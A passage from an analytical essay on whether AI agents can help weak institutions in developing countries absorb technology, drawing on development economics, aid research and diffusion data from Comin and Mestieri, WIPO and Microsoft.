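| Moving old records | Transcribe photographs of the registers and flag duplicates | Photograph the pages and authorise the supplier to hold patient data |
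| Training nurses | Answer questions at any hour in the nurses' own language | Give nurses time to learn and let them stop filling in the paper register |
| Daily use | List missed visits and draft reminders | Send a nurse to the village and answer for mistakes |

Photographing pages and visiting villages take somebody's hands. Everything else in the last column takes authority.

The middle column is no longer speculative where it involves software. As of late 2026, agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This changes the position of organisations that could never afford technical staff. An office with no programmer, for example, might once have waited a year for a contractor to connect its records to the ministry's system, but an agent might now write that connection in an afternoon.

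How much a project speeds up depends on how its time divides between the columns. Suppose one office spends twelve months on technical work and then six on approvals. An agent that cuts the technical work to one month reduces the total from eighteen months to seven. If another office spends three months on technical work and then fifteen on approvals, the same twelvefold speedup saves less than three months. Even an agent that did the technical work instantly would leave the fifteen months of approvals. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Amodei applies it to AI research, where the steps that AI has not yet sped up limit the overall gain.

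Another difficulty is that an agent can learn quickly only from written records. In the interview, Patel suggested that AI had advanced so fast in programming because a company's code is a written record of its work. Amodei agreed that a model can take in from the code what a new programmer might need six months to learn. The health office has no such record. The nurse supervisor knows which clinic inflates its vaccination figures and which register got wet in the last flood, but has never written down either fact. So the offices that most need an agent's help may also be the hardest for it to learn about.

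The agent could build the missing record by interviewing staff over the phone, as a conscientious new employee would. But staff may hide the truth if their clinic inflates its figures, and they may be unhelpful if they expect the system to replace them.

### Checking without an expert

Some of the agent's work is easy to check. Suppose it transcribes 40,000 register entries from photographs. A clerk who spends thirty seconds comparing each entry with the photograph needs about 333 hours, or roughly eight working weeks. Typing the entries by hand, at two minutes each, would take 1,333 hours. The agent saves the clerk three-quarters of that time even if the clerk checks every entry, and the clerk only needs to be able to read the handwriting.

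Clinical warnings are different because if the system flags a child's dose as dangerous, someone has to know enough about the drug to tell whether the warning is right. The office wanted the system partly because few of its staff have that knowledge. It has the same problem when choosing a system. The World Bank reports that evaluation skills are limited in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and that more than half the government agencies it surveyed had no mechanism for evaluating AI's performance. The office can't rely on published research either, since only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

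The best reply is that the system should be judged against the care patients would get without it. Nurses without specialist support also make mistakes, and clinics that use paper registers lose track of patients. A system that is wrong in 3% of cases would be an improvement on a clinic that is wrong in 10%. A second AI model could review the first one's advice and refer only the disagreements to the medical officer, who might then read ten cases a day instead of several hundred.

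With that, the office would need much less knowledge, but it would still need some. Two models can make the same mistake, and then nobody hears about it. Somebody also has to measure both error rates to find out that one is 3% and the other 10%, and few clinics have ever measured their own.

### When labour is cheap

Automation is worth less where wages are low. Suppose the records system costs $150 a month and saves half of one clerk's time. If the clerk earns $200 a month, the office saves $100 worth of time but loses $50 a month overall. In a country where the clerk earns $4,000 a month, the same system saves $2,000 worth of time.

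This weakens Patel's use of revenue as a measure of what AI can do. Low spending on AI in a poor country may only reflect low wages. Even a capable AI clerk could be a bad purchase for an office there.

The argument for AI in poor countries rests more on work that nobody does now. For example, no clerk has time to search thirty registers for tuberculosis patients who have stopped collecting their medicine, but a list of those patients could be valuable whatever clerks earn. This is also why the World Bank puts more weight on jobs that AI could improve than on jobs it could replace. But the benefit is better health, while the $150 has to come out of the office's budget, so an office may be unable to pay for a system it has an excellent reason to adopt.

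### Working around what remains

The argument's most ambitious claim is that institutions can work around whatever AI does not supply. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) imagined AI helping to lift billions of people out of poverty over five to ten years. Amodei suggested that AI could also help governments provide services that people are entitled to but often do not receive, by explaining what each person is owed and helping them comply with confusing rules. The state could then do more without waiting for a better-trained civil service. Amodei was less confident about these ideas about government than about those on poverty and disease, and thought the pace the essay described was probably near the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

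By February 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was distinguishing more sharply between rich and poor countries. Markets in rich countries work well enough to bring AI's benefits to people, but he worried that people in the developing world would "get left behind" and said that getting medicines to them "won't happen on its own". His example was polio, which persists in remote places despite half a century of vaccines and determined campaigns. He called this the hardest case and expected most uses of AI to spread more easily. Still, a nurse needs little expertise to give a vaccine, so a shortage of expertise can't be the main reason vaccines fail to reach people.

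In business, a common workaround is to replace the organisation that won't change. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises Amodei's January essay as arguing that start-ups will connect cautious companies to AI, or replace them if that fails. This could work for a bank or a travel agency, but a start-up can't replace the health office, because the law gives the office its power to spend public money and run the clinics. A private chain of clinics could attract the patients who can pay and leave the office with the rest.

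The need for official authority may be easier to reduce than it looks. If the ministry approves one contract, one set of forms and one privacy rule for the whole country, a hundred district offices no longer need to do so separately. An agent could draft all three. The approvals that took fifteen months might then take a week in each district, after one long delay in the capital. But a mistake in the approved version would reach every clinic.

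Trust is harder to supply this way. A mother may refuse to give her child's details to a system run from abroad, even if it explains itself well in her language. Several years of good service might persuade her, but an agent can do little to speed up that process.

Even a country that absorbs AI well might not catch up economically. In the interview, Patel pointed out that poor countries have grown fast when outside capital and know-how were combined with underused workers. If AI makes labour abundant everywhere, those workers no longer attract the capital. Amodei replied that growth is stronger when it comes from within, and proposed building data centres in Africa and starting some AI-driven drug companies in developing countries, with local people supervising the models. These proposals describe parts of a good outcome, but give investors no particular reason to choose those countries.

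### Where the weakest users should move fastest

AI's fast early spread does not settle which view is right. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. By contrast, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The comparison switches from lower-income to middle-income countries, which makes AI's spread look faster. People who expect productivity gains to follow slowly also expect access to spread fast, so fast access is consistent with their view too.

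The two views disagree about how intensively organisations will use AI. If AI can do much of the absorbing, then among organisations with similar electricity, connections and budgets, those with the weakest skills should deepen their use fastest. An agent adds little technical skill to an office that already employs three programmers, but it greatly expands what an office with none can attempt. In the Nelson–Phelps model, c should rise most where it started lowest. On the slow view, the better-staffed office should pull further ahead, because its staff can judge the agent's work and reorganise around it.

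The World Bank's early figures support the slow view. One in five small firms it surveyed across six developing economies uses AI chatbots, only a modestly smaller share than in the United States, but mostly for looking things up, writing and translating. More capable and productive firms also make more sophisticated use of AI. But the use of chatbots to answer questions is weak evidence about agents that can install and adapt a system. A fairer test would compare district offices two or three years after they received the same agents, and count how many patient visits the nurses record, how often they look up a history, and how many of the missed appointments on the list lead to a visit. If the offices with no technical staff have improved most on all three measures, the agents have probably done much of the absorbing.

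## The view that capability without institutions does harm

The first two views disagree about how much a weak institution gains from AI, and how soon. The third view is that AI can leave an institution worse off. The district health office might install its records system, send the ministry excellent figures, and know less about its patients than it did with paper registers.

The argument comes from research on foreign aid. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked why many states had gained so little ability to carry out their own policies after governments and donors spent decades and billions of dollars on administrative reform. They described two habits that allow failure to continue. One is "isomorphic mimicry", copying the outward form of a successful institution without its function. The other is premature load bearing, giving an organisation tasks beyond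 its capability, so that it fails or only appears to perform them.

### Courthouses without judges

In the Solomon Islands, which were recovering from violence in the early 2000s, an international mission paid millions of dollars for a modern courthouse and jail. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year. Magistrates seldom visited, and the backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Mozambique passed new public finance laws and installed an advanced information system. By the standard donors use, its financial management scored higher than that of any other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But the country averaged a B for laws and formal procedures and a C for what officials did in practice. Officials in the spending ministries said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they lacked. Still, money moved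 through the system more efficiently after the reform.

A 1996 survey of rural schools in several Indian states found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the government began a national programme that paid for buildings, new teachers and training. Enrolment rose and many schools improved physically, but when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%.

Pritchett and colleagues chose these cases because they knew them well, so the cases illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. To estimate that, they used international ratings of state capability. They assumed that each country started from nothing at independence, which gives the fastest average progress it could have made since. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 after sixty years. It had gained at most 0.025 points a year, and would need 300 years at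 that pace to gain the remaining 7.5. The fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average, and the next fifteen 209.

These figures are rough. The average for the weakest group ranges from 325 to 1,204 years depending on the rating used, and a straight-line projection doesn't account for a country speeding up. The figures are good evidence that state capability has grown very slowly in many places, but not that copied forms or excessive loads are the cause.

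Pritchett and colleagues attribute this to incentives. A public organisation can justify itself by its results or by pointing to a method that experts have approved elsewhere. If the approved method is enough to secure funding, managers have little reason to risk anything new, and staff do best by following the rules. Donors encourage this because they find it easier to count training sessions and new laws than better-run courts.

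### How a good system could fail the health office

Outside supply could produce both problems in the health office even if the records system works as promised. Imitation would come first. A donor pays for the system because it succeeded in another country, the ministry holds a launch, and the office gets credit for being modern before anyone has checked whether patients are better off.

Because the software can handle any amount of data, the ministry then replaces the monthly totals with a weekly report on every patient. A nurse who sees 40 patients a day and needs three extra minutes for each form loses two hours a day. The paper register allowed blanks where nobody had taken a reading, but the software rejects incomplete forms, so the nurse starts entering a normal temperature and blood pressure for patients nobody has measured. The ministry receives complete figures on time, but the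 AI bases its warnings on invented readings.

If patients then come to harm, none of the obvious remedies gives the nurse back the two hours, though each seems reasonable. The ministry can buy a better model or retrain the nurses, and the donor can put its own staff into two clinics and get excellent results there. Pritchett and colleagues list much the same responses to failed reforms: a better policy, more training, a protected project, more money.

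### Which tasks carry the most risk

Some tasks need much less from an institution than others. *Solutions When the Solution is the Problem* (Pritchett and Woolcock, 2004) classifies public services by two features. A task is discretionary if the person doing it must act on important information that nobody can fully specify in advance. It is transaction-intensive if it requires many separate dealings, usually face to face.

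Setting an interest rate takes a great deal of judgement but few transactions, so "10 smart people" can do it. Pritchett and Woolcock call such tasks policies. They call vaccination a programme, because it takes millions of transactions but little judgement, since almost every child of a given age needs the same injection. Treating sick people takes both, and they call it a practice. Practices cause the most trouble because large organisations work by writing rules and checking that staff follow them, and rules do not determine the right action in a practice.

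One service can contain all three. In a benefits agency, setting eligibility criteria is a policy, paying people who clearly qualify is a programme, and deciding marginal cases is a practice.

The classification predates today's AI, but it can be applied to AI's uses.

| Task | Judgement needed | Transactions | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rainfall | Little | Few, since one forecast serves a whole district | The rain comes or it doesn't |
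| Screening images for disease | Some, in borderline images | Many | Later tests, if somebody records them |
| Deciding benefit claims | Little in plain cases, much in marginal ones | Many | An appeal, if the claimant knows how to make one |
| Judging court cases | Much | Many | An appeal, though good judges may disagree about the answer |

Pritchett and Woolcock wrote that discretionary decisions cannot be mechanised, and AI has made that partly out of date. A language model can take account of a rambling letter from a claimant, which no earlier program could have done. But they also pointed out that it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a discretionary decision was right. A supervisor who can't tell whether a caseworker judged a marginal claim correctly can't tell whether an AI system did either.

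This makes rainfall forecasting the safest use in the table. A weak institution can adopt it and find out within a season whether it works. Screening is nearly as easy to check where there are follow-up tests, but it creates work for other people. If a tool correctly flags 300 patients a month and the district's one specialist can see 60, the queue grows by 240 a month.

Courts are at the other extreme, and a court with 800 cases waiting may be the most tempted to use AI, since a system could perhaps draft 800 judgments in a day. But in a dispute over inherited land, the families have different evidence and disagree about what counts as evidence. A judgment does little to settle the dispute unless the losing family accepts it.

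### Technology as an amplifier

Premature load bearing is about institutions that take on too much. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) made a more general argument about who benefits from information technology. Toyama argued that technology multiplies people's existing intent and ability but can't substitute for either where it is missing.

Toyama gives three reasons why this favours people who are already well off. They have better access, since technology costs money and companies design it for customers who can pay. They have greater capacity to use it. They are also more likely to be motivated to use it for long-term gain, although Toyama adds that most people, rich or poor, prefer entertainment after a hard day's work. To show the effect of capacity alone, Toyama imagines a researcher and a poor farmer who each get a computer with an internet connection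 and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher raises far more because of education, confidence and contacts. Toyama also cites Mark Warschauer's studies of schools, in which computers helped well-run schools with strong teachers and had no effect or a bad one in schools struggling with the basics.

Multiplication alone produces only some of the effects Toyama attributes to it. Suppose one office settles 100 claims a week and another settles 20. A tool that doubles the output of both widens the gap from 80 claims to 160, but the stronger office is still five times as productive. For that ratio to grow, as Toyama expects, the tool must multiply the stronger office's output by a larger factor.

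AI weakens the argument about capacity because it supplies some of that capacity. The farmer could now have a chatbot write the appeal, which would still have to reach somebody with money. The argument about intent is harder to answer. If the head of a benefits office wants to save money by delaying payments, an AI system can write every claimant a polite and plausible request for further documents. An official writing the letters by hand could obstruct far fewer people.

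### Limits on absorbing aid

Economists who study aid similarly worry that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Suppose a ministry has ten auditors who can each supervise five projects properly. If donors double the number of projects from 50 to 100, the auditors have to neglect half of them or check all of them badly. The ministry has probably also funded its best ideas first, which leaves weaker ones for the new money.

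Clemens and Radelet (2005), in *The Millennium Challenge Account*, considered how much aid an American programme could usefully give to poor countries with relatively good policies, and for how long. They found that countries that would have been candidates in the 1970s used aid well but needed steady and fairly large amounts of it for decades. They concluded that hoping for rapid development from a large, brief burst of money was "probably wishful thinking". Spreading aid over twenty years may make a sum useful that would overwhelm a ministry in two.

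Later work cautiously supports the idea of falling returns. In *Counting Chickens When They Hatch* (2012), Clemens, Radelet, Rikhil Bhavnani and Samuel Bazzi re-analysed three influential studies of aid and growth. They found that growth tended to rise modestly after aid increased, but that the effect varied greatly between countries and shrank at high levels of aid.

AI differs from aid in ways that could reduce the harm and ways that could increase it. AI can do some of the auditors' work itself, but money can't help until the ministry has hired somebody. A finance ministry can, however, refuse a grant or ask for it in instalments, while AI also reaches an office through its staff's phones, at a pace nobody there has chosen.

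### The steel axes

A new tool can also do harm when people can get it without going through those who controlled the old one. Lauriston Sharp's *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952) describes the classic case, drawing on fieldwork in the 1930s among the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal peoples of Cape York Peninsula, in northern Australia. *Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984) summarises Sharp's account.

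Men made and owned the stone axes, but everybody needed them. The stone came from quarries about 650 km to the south, and older men got it from trading partners they met at large ceremonies. Women, children and young men had to borrow an axe from an older male relative, and each loan confirmed his authority over the borrower.

Then missionaries began to hand out steel axes as wages and gifts to women and young people as well as men. Older men, who distrusted the missionaries, often went without, and some had to borrow from women or younger relatives. The trading partnerships declined, which gave people less reason to attend the ceremonies. Sharp predicted that the whole belief system would collapse, because it had no place for steel axes and the many other new goods.

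Taylor went to live in one of the communities in 1968 to find out what had happened, and reports in *Goods and Gods* that the collapse had not come. People still knew their clans' sacred sites and stories. They had added the newcomers to old myths and invented a ceremony for reopening a house after a death. Men still owned the axes, and women still borrowed them. Taylor argues that Sharp thought the belief system was much more rigid than it was, and that the anxiety Sharp saw reflected the temporary problem of securing a regular supply of European goods. The people solved that problem by inviting the Anglican church to set up a mission.

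The drawback of that solution was that the mission gave one outsider control over everybody, whereas many people had held a little authority in the old society. Taylor's thesis concludes that by the 1970s the community had kept some of its fundamental values but had also created a permanent place for outside managers. The community also had serious trouble with alcohol and violence, which Taylor does not blame on the axes. The mission and government rule came along with the steel, so nobody can isolate the effect of the axes.

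Sharp was therefore wrong about the collapse but had a point about who gained control. The account also shows that not everyone lost, since women and young men gained some freedom from their elders.

Something similar could happen in the health office. Nurses who are unsure about a patient now telephone the medical officer. The officer also learns from these calls which clinic has run out of a drug and which nurse is struggling, though nobody has ever listed this as a purpose of the calls. If the nurses ask a chatbot instead, they may get faster answers and be scolded less, but the officer will stop hearing about these problems.

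### Four kinds of harm

Critics of premature AI often fail to distinguish between several harms that have different remedies. The mildest is waste, as when an agency pays for a system that staff ignore or that takes more of their time than it saves. The agency loses the money, but the harm stops when it cancels the contract.

An AI system can make errors at scale even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Suppose a hundred caseworkers handle 100,000 claims and wrongly refuse 5,000 of them, more or less at random. An AI system wrongly refuses only 3,000, but all of these come from seasonal workers, whose irregular income it misreads. The caseworkers would have approved some seasonal workers, and the others might have heard about it and appealed. When the AI system refuses them all, they may assume that the law excludes them. But once somebody finds the fault, a single correction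 fixes it for everyone, which is much easier than retraining a hundred people.

An institution can also lose the skills it would need to take work back from an AI system. Suppose an office has ten caseworkers, two leave each year, and it doesn't replace them because the system is doing well. Each unfilled post is a sensible saving, but after five years nobody there has ever decided a claim by hand. If the law then changes in a way the system handles badly, the office can neither do the work nor explain to a supplier what is wrong. This resembles the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described in firms, which also came about through steps that were sensible at the time.

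Finally, power can shift to whoever controls the tool. Suppose the law grants a benefit to anyone "unable to work", and caseworkers have always interpreted that phrase. An AI system then turns it into a score with a cut-off. Whoever sets the cut-off now decides who gets the benefit, even if that person is an engineer abroad and parliament has not changed the law. Dependence on a foreign supplier makes this worse, but it could happen just as easily with software from another ministry in the same country.

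Better AI should reduce waste and error, but it may make the other two harms more likely. When a system often makes mistakes, staff keep checking its work and so stay in practice. If it is right 99.9% of the time, they have little reason to keep checking, and their managers have little reason to pay them to.

### Whether weak institutions should wait

Institutions often develop by carrying a load. Abramovitz thought that technological opportunity puts pressure on countries to change. A court that never hears a difficult case won't learn to decide one. The term "premature" can become circular, as "social capability" can, if we call a load premature only after the institution has failed under it.

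Pritchett and colleagues could accept most of this, since they also want organisations to learn by solving their own problems. They object to loads that prevent learning because the organisation has to hide its failures to keep its funding. The nurse who invents readings learns only how to enter what the software will accept. An agency can avoid circularity by setting its limit in advance. For example, if appeals take longer than thirty days for two months running, it might send fewer claims through the AI system until they take thirty days or less.

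A reply to Toyama in Boston Review objects that most projects fail, even in Silicon Valley, and that the successes are what matter. This is a good reason to tolerate waste, but a weaker reason to tolerate the other harms. When a start-up fails, its customers can go elsewhere, but people whose benefits agency fails have no other agency to apply to.

The evidence from aid is also disputed. In 2004 William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman found that a well-known result, that aid raises growth in countries with good policies, did not hold when they added more data. Donors often send more money to countries in trouble, so a weak link between aid and growth may be poor evidence of aid's effects. People who worry about AI would do better to base their case on the slow growth of state capability and on whether anybody can detect the errors in a particular task, since neither depends on that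 dispute.

The most serious difficulty with this view is that waiting also harms people. If the weakest states need centuries to build good institutions, nobody can reasonably ask their citizens to go without AI until then. Suppose a warning system would prevent 20 deaths a year in a district, and training someone to check its advice takes three years. Holding the system back until the training is finished would mean 60 deaths that it could have prevented.

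Pritchett and colleagues advise waiting only for work that takes judgement and many personal dealings. They say that vaccines, or a cure for cancer if anyone finds one, should reach everybody as fast as possible. A dosage warning falls somewhere between the two. Possible waste is a poor reason to withhold it, and so is possible error if nurses make more mistakes without the system. The case for delay is stronger where the harm would outlast the system, as when an office can no longer do the work itself. Even then, the office may not have to delay. It could switch the warnings on at once and have nurses work out every tenth dose themselves before they see the system's answer. That would keep them in practice and give the medical officer a regular count of how often the nurses and the system disagree.

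## Whether deep use follows arrival, from the telegraph to chatbots

The slow view and the view that AI can do much of the absorbing itself differ over how heavily countries will use AI once it arrives. There is too little history of AI use to settle this, but economists have records of how heavily countries used earlier foreign technologies, from cotton spindles to mobile networks. If latecomers usually ended up using those technologies as heavily as the pioneers did, there would be little reason to expect a lasting gap in AI use.

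### Late or low

In 1994 Vietnam had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization. Computer counts from a single year are not enough to tell whether Vietnam was following the American path fourteen years late and would eventually reach the American level, or was on a lower path that never would.

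The usual method for separating a technology's arrival from the depth of its use began with *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which compared how the use of 15 technologies grew over two centuries in 166 countries. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but a country's curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later. This shift gives the adoption lag, which averaged 45 years. Comin and Hobijn estimated that differences in adoption accounted for at least 25% of the differences in income per person between countries.

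Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added the vertical shift. A country whose curve runs below the others, even after allowing for a late start, has a low intensity of use. Leaving out corrections for labour costs and for trends that groups of countries share, the curve they fitted is

log(use) = a + log(income) + gt + b ln(t − τ − D).

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and a is a level specific to each country and technology. For each technology, g and b are the same in every country. Including income matters because poorer countries would buy fewer telephones or cars anyway.

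The last term makes it possible to estimate when the technology arrived. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so with b = 1 this term adds about 20% a year to use five years after arrival, but only 5% a year after twenty. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. Once the curves have straightened, the remaining gap between two countries reflects the difference in intensity.

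Suppose two countries have the same income, and the telephone reaches one in 1880 and the other in 1920. If only the timing differs, the first country has nine times as many telephones in 1925 but 1.7 times as many in 1980, and the ratio keeps falling towards 1. If the second country also uses telephones half as intensively, the ratio levels off at 2 instead.

Intensity in this sense combines how many producers use a technology with how much of it each one uses. Weak absorptive capacity would reduce intensity, but so could high taxes, missing roads, scarce credit or a powerful group that dislikes the technology. Comin and Mestieri do not try to separate these causes, so low intensity alone does not prove that absorptive capacity is weak.

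### Faster arrival and a wider gap in use

Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They kept the 65% of estimates in which the lag was both plausible and precise, and compared seventeen "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with everyone else. Their trend lines imply these typical values:

| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western |
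|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

A technology invented in 1820 typically took 42 years longer to reach non-Western countries than Western ones. For one invented in 1983, the gap was about three years. But over the same period, intensity of use in non-Western countries fell from more than half the Western level to about a quarter.

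Comin and Mestieri still found a widening gap in use after changing their method in several ways. The gap was somewhat smaller when they let demand for technology rise faster than income, and smallest when they assumed that a technology stops improving once it is invented. They also considered whether intensity had dropped once, around 1860, and then stayed low. A steady decline fits the data better, but there is no sign of recovery in either case.

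Comin and Mestieri then used a growth model to estimate how the two trends would have affected incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the model, the trends in adoption widen the income gap 2.95-fold, compared with 3.9-fold in the historical estimates, so they account for about three-quarters of the divergence. Comin and Mestieri put the share at 80% in the working-paper version.

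Differences in when technologies arrived produced about half of the income divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, faster arrival pushed incomes closer together, but differences in how intensively technologies were used more than offset this. In the model, if intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. If arrival lags had never shortened but intensity had changed as it actually did, the income gap would have widened 3.5-fold.

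The match with real incomes is impressive because Comin and Mestieri estimated lags and intensity separately for each technology and did not adjust them to fit the growth of whole economies. But their model assumes that using less technology makes a country less productive. Poverty could also explain some of the low use, if countries that stayed poor for other reasons failed to build the roads and power lines that make a technology worth using. The slow view depends only on the more modest finding that a technology's arrival did not lead to equal use across countries.

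### Thirty-one technologies

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies by adding wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The mean adoption lag across 139 countries was 41 years. By technology, it ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 for 4G mobile networks, with spindles at 117 and the internet at 6.

| Technology | Year of invention | Mean adoption lag | Intensity relative to advanced economies | Unit of measurement |
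|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% | Spindles |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years | 72% | Telegrams |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% | Telephone lines |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% | Electricity produced |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% | Computers |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% | Cellphone users |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years | 99% | Electricity generated |
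| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% | Internet users |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 years | 110% | People within reach of a network |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 years | 98% | People within reach of a network |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 years | 135% | People within reach of a network |

WIPO's six-year figure for the internet is the average time until it first arrived in each of just 43 countries, rich ones included. It need not contradict the World Bank's estimate that the internet took 20 years to reach lower-income countries.

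Differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in arrival lags as differences between countries do. That makes AI's quick arrival less surprising, since it runs on devices and networks that people already had. It also means we can learn little about a country from a short lag.

Fink and colleagues put the average intensity in developing economies at 53% of the advanced level. This seems too high, because the average covers all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for advanced economies, whose own average is 100% by construction. Removing those lowers the figure to about 43%. The percentages in the table have the same problem, so the true gaps for computers and the internet are probably wider than the table shows.

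### Has the gap in use begun to close?

Fink and colleagues found the same divergence as Comin and Mestieri among technologies invented before 1990, but it was slower. Developing economies' relative intensity fell by 0.29% for each later year of invention. Among technologies invented after 1990, it rose by 1.22% for each later year. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of the agency's 2026 flagship report that draws on the working paper, calls this encouraging and suggests that generative AI may follow the same course. If so, this would be the best historical evidence for the optimists.

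But the only technologies in the later group are 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data on them measure coverage. A farmer near a mast counts as covered even if they have never owned a phone. Coverage is part of access, one of the six stages from technical capability to productivity gain, while the older series measure equipment, users or output.

In Fink and colleagues' trend lines, developing economies reach about a third of advanced economies' intensity for a technology invented in 1983 and 103% for one invented in 1991. The change in measurement probably explains this jump, which comes exactly where the data switch from use to coverage. It's hard to see what else could have tripled poor countries' relative use of technology over eight years of inventions. Mobile phones are measured both ways, and their figure is 43% when based on users and about 100% or more when based on people near a mast.

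The 135% figure for 4G must come largely from the model's adjustments for income and time of arrival. Advanced economies already cover nearly everyone, so the share of people covered in developing economies cannot be a third higher.

The trend also rests on only three data points, and the second is lower than the first. Only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data had usable estimates. The arrival dates are also uncertain, because Fink and colleagues treat an estimate as plausible even if it puts a country's adoption of a technology up to ten years before its invention. That margin is harmless for spindles, but it is five times the mean lag for 4G.

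Wind power is better evidence for WIPO. The data measure electricity generated, and developing economies reach 99% of the advanced economies' level. However, usable estimates exist for only 32 countries, and wind power differs from AI in how much its users have to change. An electricity company can put up turbines without households or offices doing anything differently, but a tax office has to change how it works to gain much from AI.

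The evidence against WIPO also has a weakness, because it is old. Comin and Hobijn published the dataset behind the older series in 2009, before smartphones had spread through poorer countries. The gaps in phone and internet use have probably narrowed since then. Many countries did leapfrog, taking up mobile phones without first building the fixed lines that richer countries had. Some then built new services on those phones, such as mobile money.

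WIPO also notes that the timing fits a change in income growth. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian argued in 2021 that poorer economies have on average grown faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s. Fink and colleagues do not claim that digital technology caused this, and Imam and Temple did not find that countries left the lowest productivity group any faster after 1995.

Personal computers and the internet are therefore the closest precedents for AI in these data. Both arrived quickly by historical standards, but outside the advanced economies their use levelled off at half the advanced economies' intensity or less. AI also depends on them, so people without an internet connection are likely to go without AI too.

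### Who has tried AI

AI's adoption lag is close to zero. WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. The US share of traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70% at first to about 25% a month later, and then to roughly 20%. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had about 500 million monthly users.

Arrival now hardly differs between countries, so the remaining question is how widely and how deeply people use the technology within each one. The broadest data on spread are Microsoft's estimates of how many people of working age have used generative AI at all. The table combines the figures in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with its second-quarter figures, as reported by IT之家.

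| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South has widened throughout in percentage points, but relative growth in use was almost the same over the whole period, at 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

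We would also expect a widening gap at this stage if the South were simply late. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few people are left to join. Suppose use in every country passes through 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 75% in successive periods, and one country starts two periods after another. The gap between them is 15 points when the leader reaches 20%, grows to 40 points when the leader reaches 60%, and shrinks back to 15 by the time the leader reaches 75%. Someone who looked only at the first five periods would see divergence, even though the follower was going to catch up completely.

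Comin and Mestieri's method can't yet show whether poorer countries are adopting late or will settle at a lower level of use, because it needs a curve that has visibly started to bend. Use in the leading countries may be starting to level off. Singapore gained 2.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 and only 0.9 in the second, to reach 64.3%, though one slow quarter proves little. If use in poorer countries keeps rising after the leaders level off, the gap was at least partly a delay, whereas levelling off at 30% would mean a lasting difference.

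The South's present share is 56% of the North's, and its similarity to WIPO's 53% for older technologies is a coincidence. WIPO's figure adjusts for income and reflects how much technology a country uses, while Microsoft's 56% comes from a plain count of people.

### How much of the gap is a missing connection

Part of the gap in first use comes from unequal access to electricity and the internet. Microsoft puts the share of people online at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. People in the North are therefore 1.3 times as likely to use AI among those online, compared with 1.8 times in the whole population. If the South had the North's internet access and its online population used AI at the present rate, 21% of its people would have used AI in the first quarter, and the gap would have been about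 half as wide.

These calculations are rough. The internet figures cover people of all ages and come from 2024. Microsoft also uses internet access to estimate AI use, so the two sets of numbers are not independent.

Even so, they suggest that starting to use AI takes little absorptive capacity once someone is online. This supports the optimists' view, although AI can't supply internet connections to people who lack them.

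Microsoft's estimates cover some populations less well than others. Microsoft probably sees less activity on its own products in places where most people go online by phone, so its estimates there depend more on adjustments. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the figures, warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. China's population is large enough that an error there could noticeably change the world total.

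### Better languages and surprising middle-income countries

Twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between June 2025 and March 2026 are in Asia. Use rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan, and by at least 30% in Mongolia and Laos. The starting levels were very different, with use rising from about 26% of working-age people to 37% in South Korea and from about 9% to 12.4% in Thailand. Thailand then reached 13.4% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

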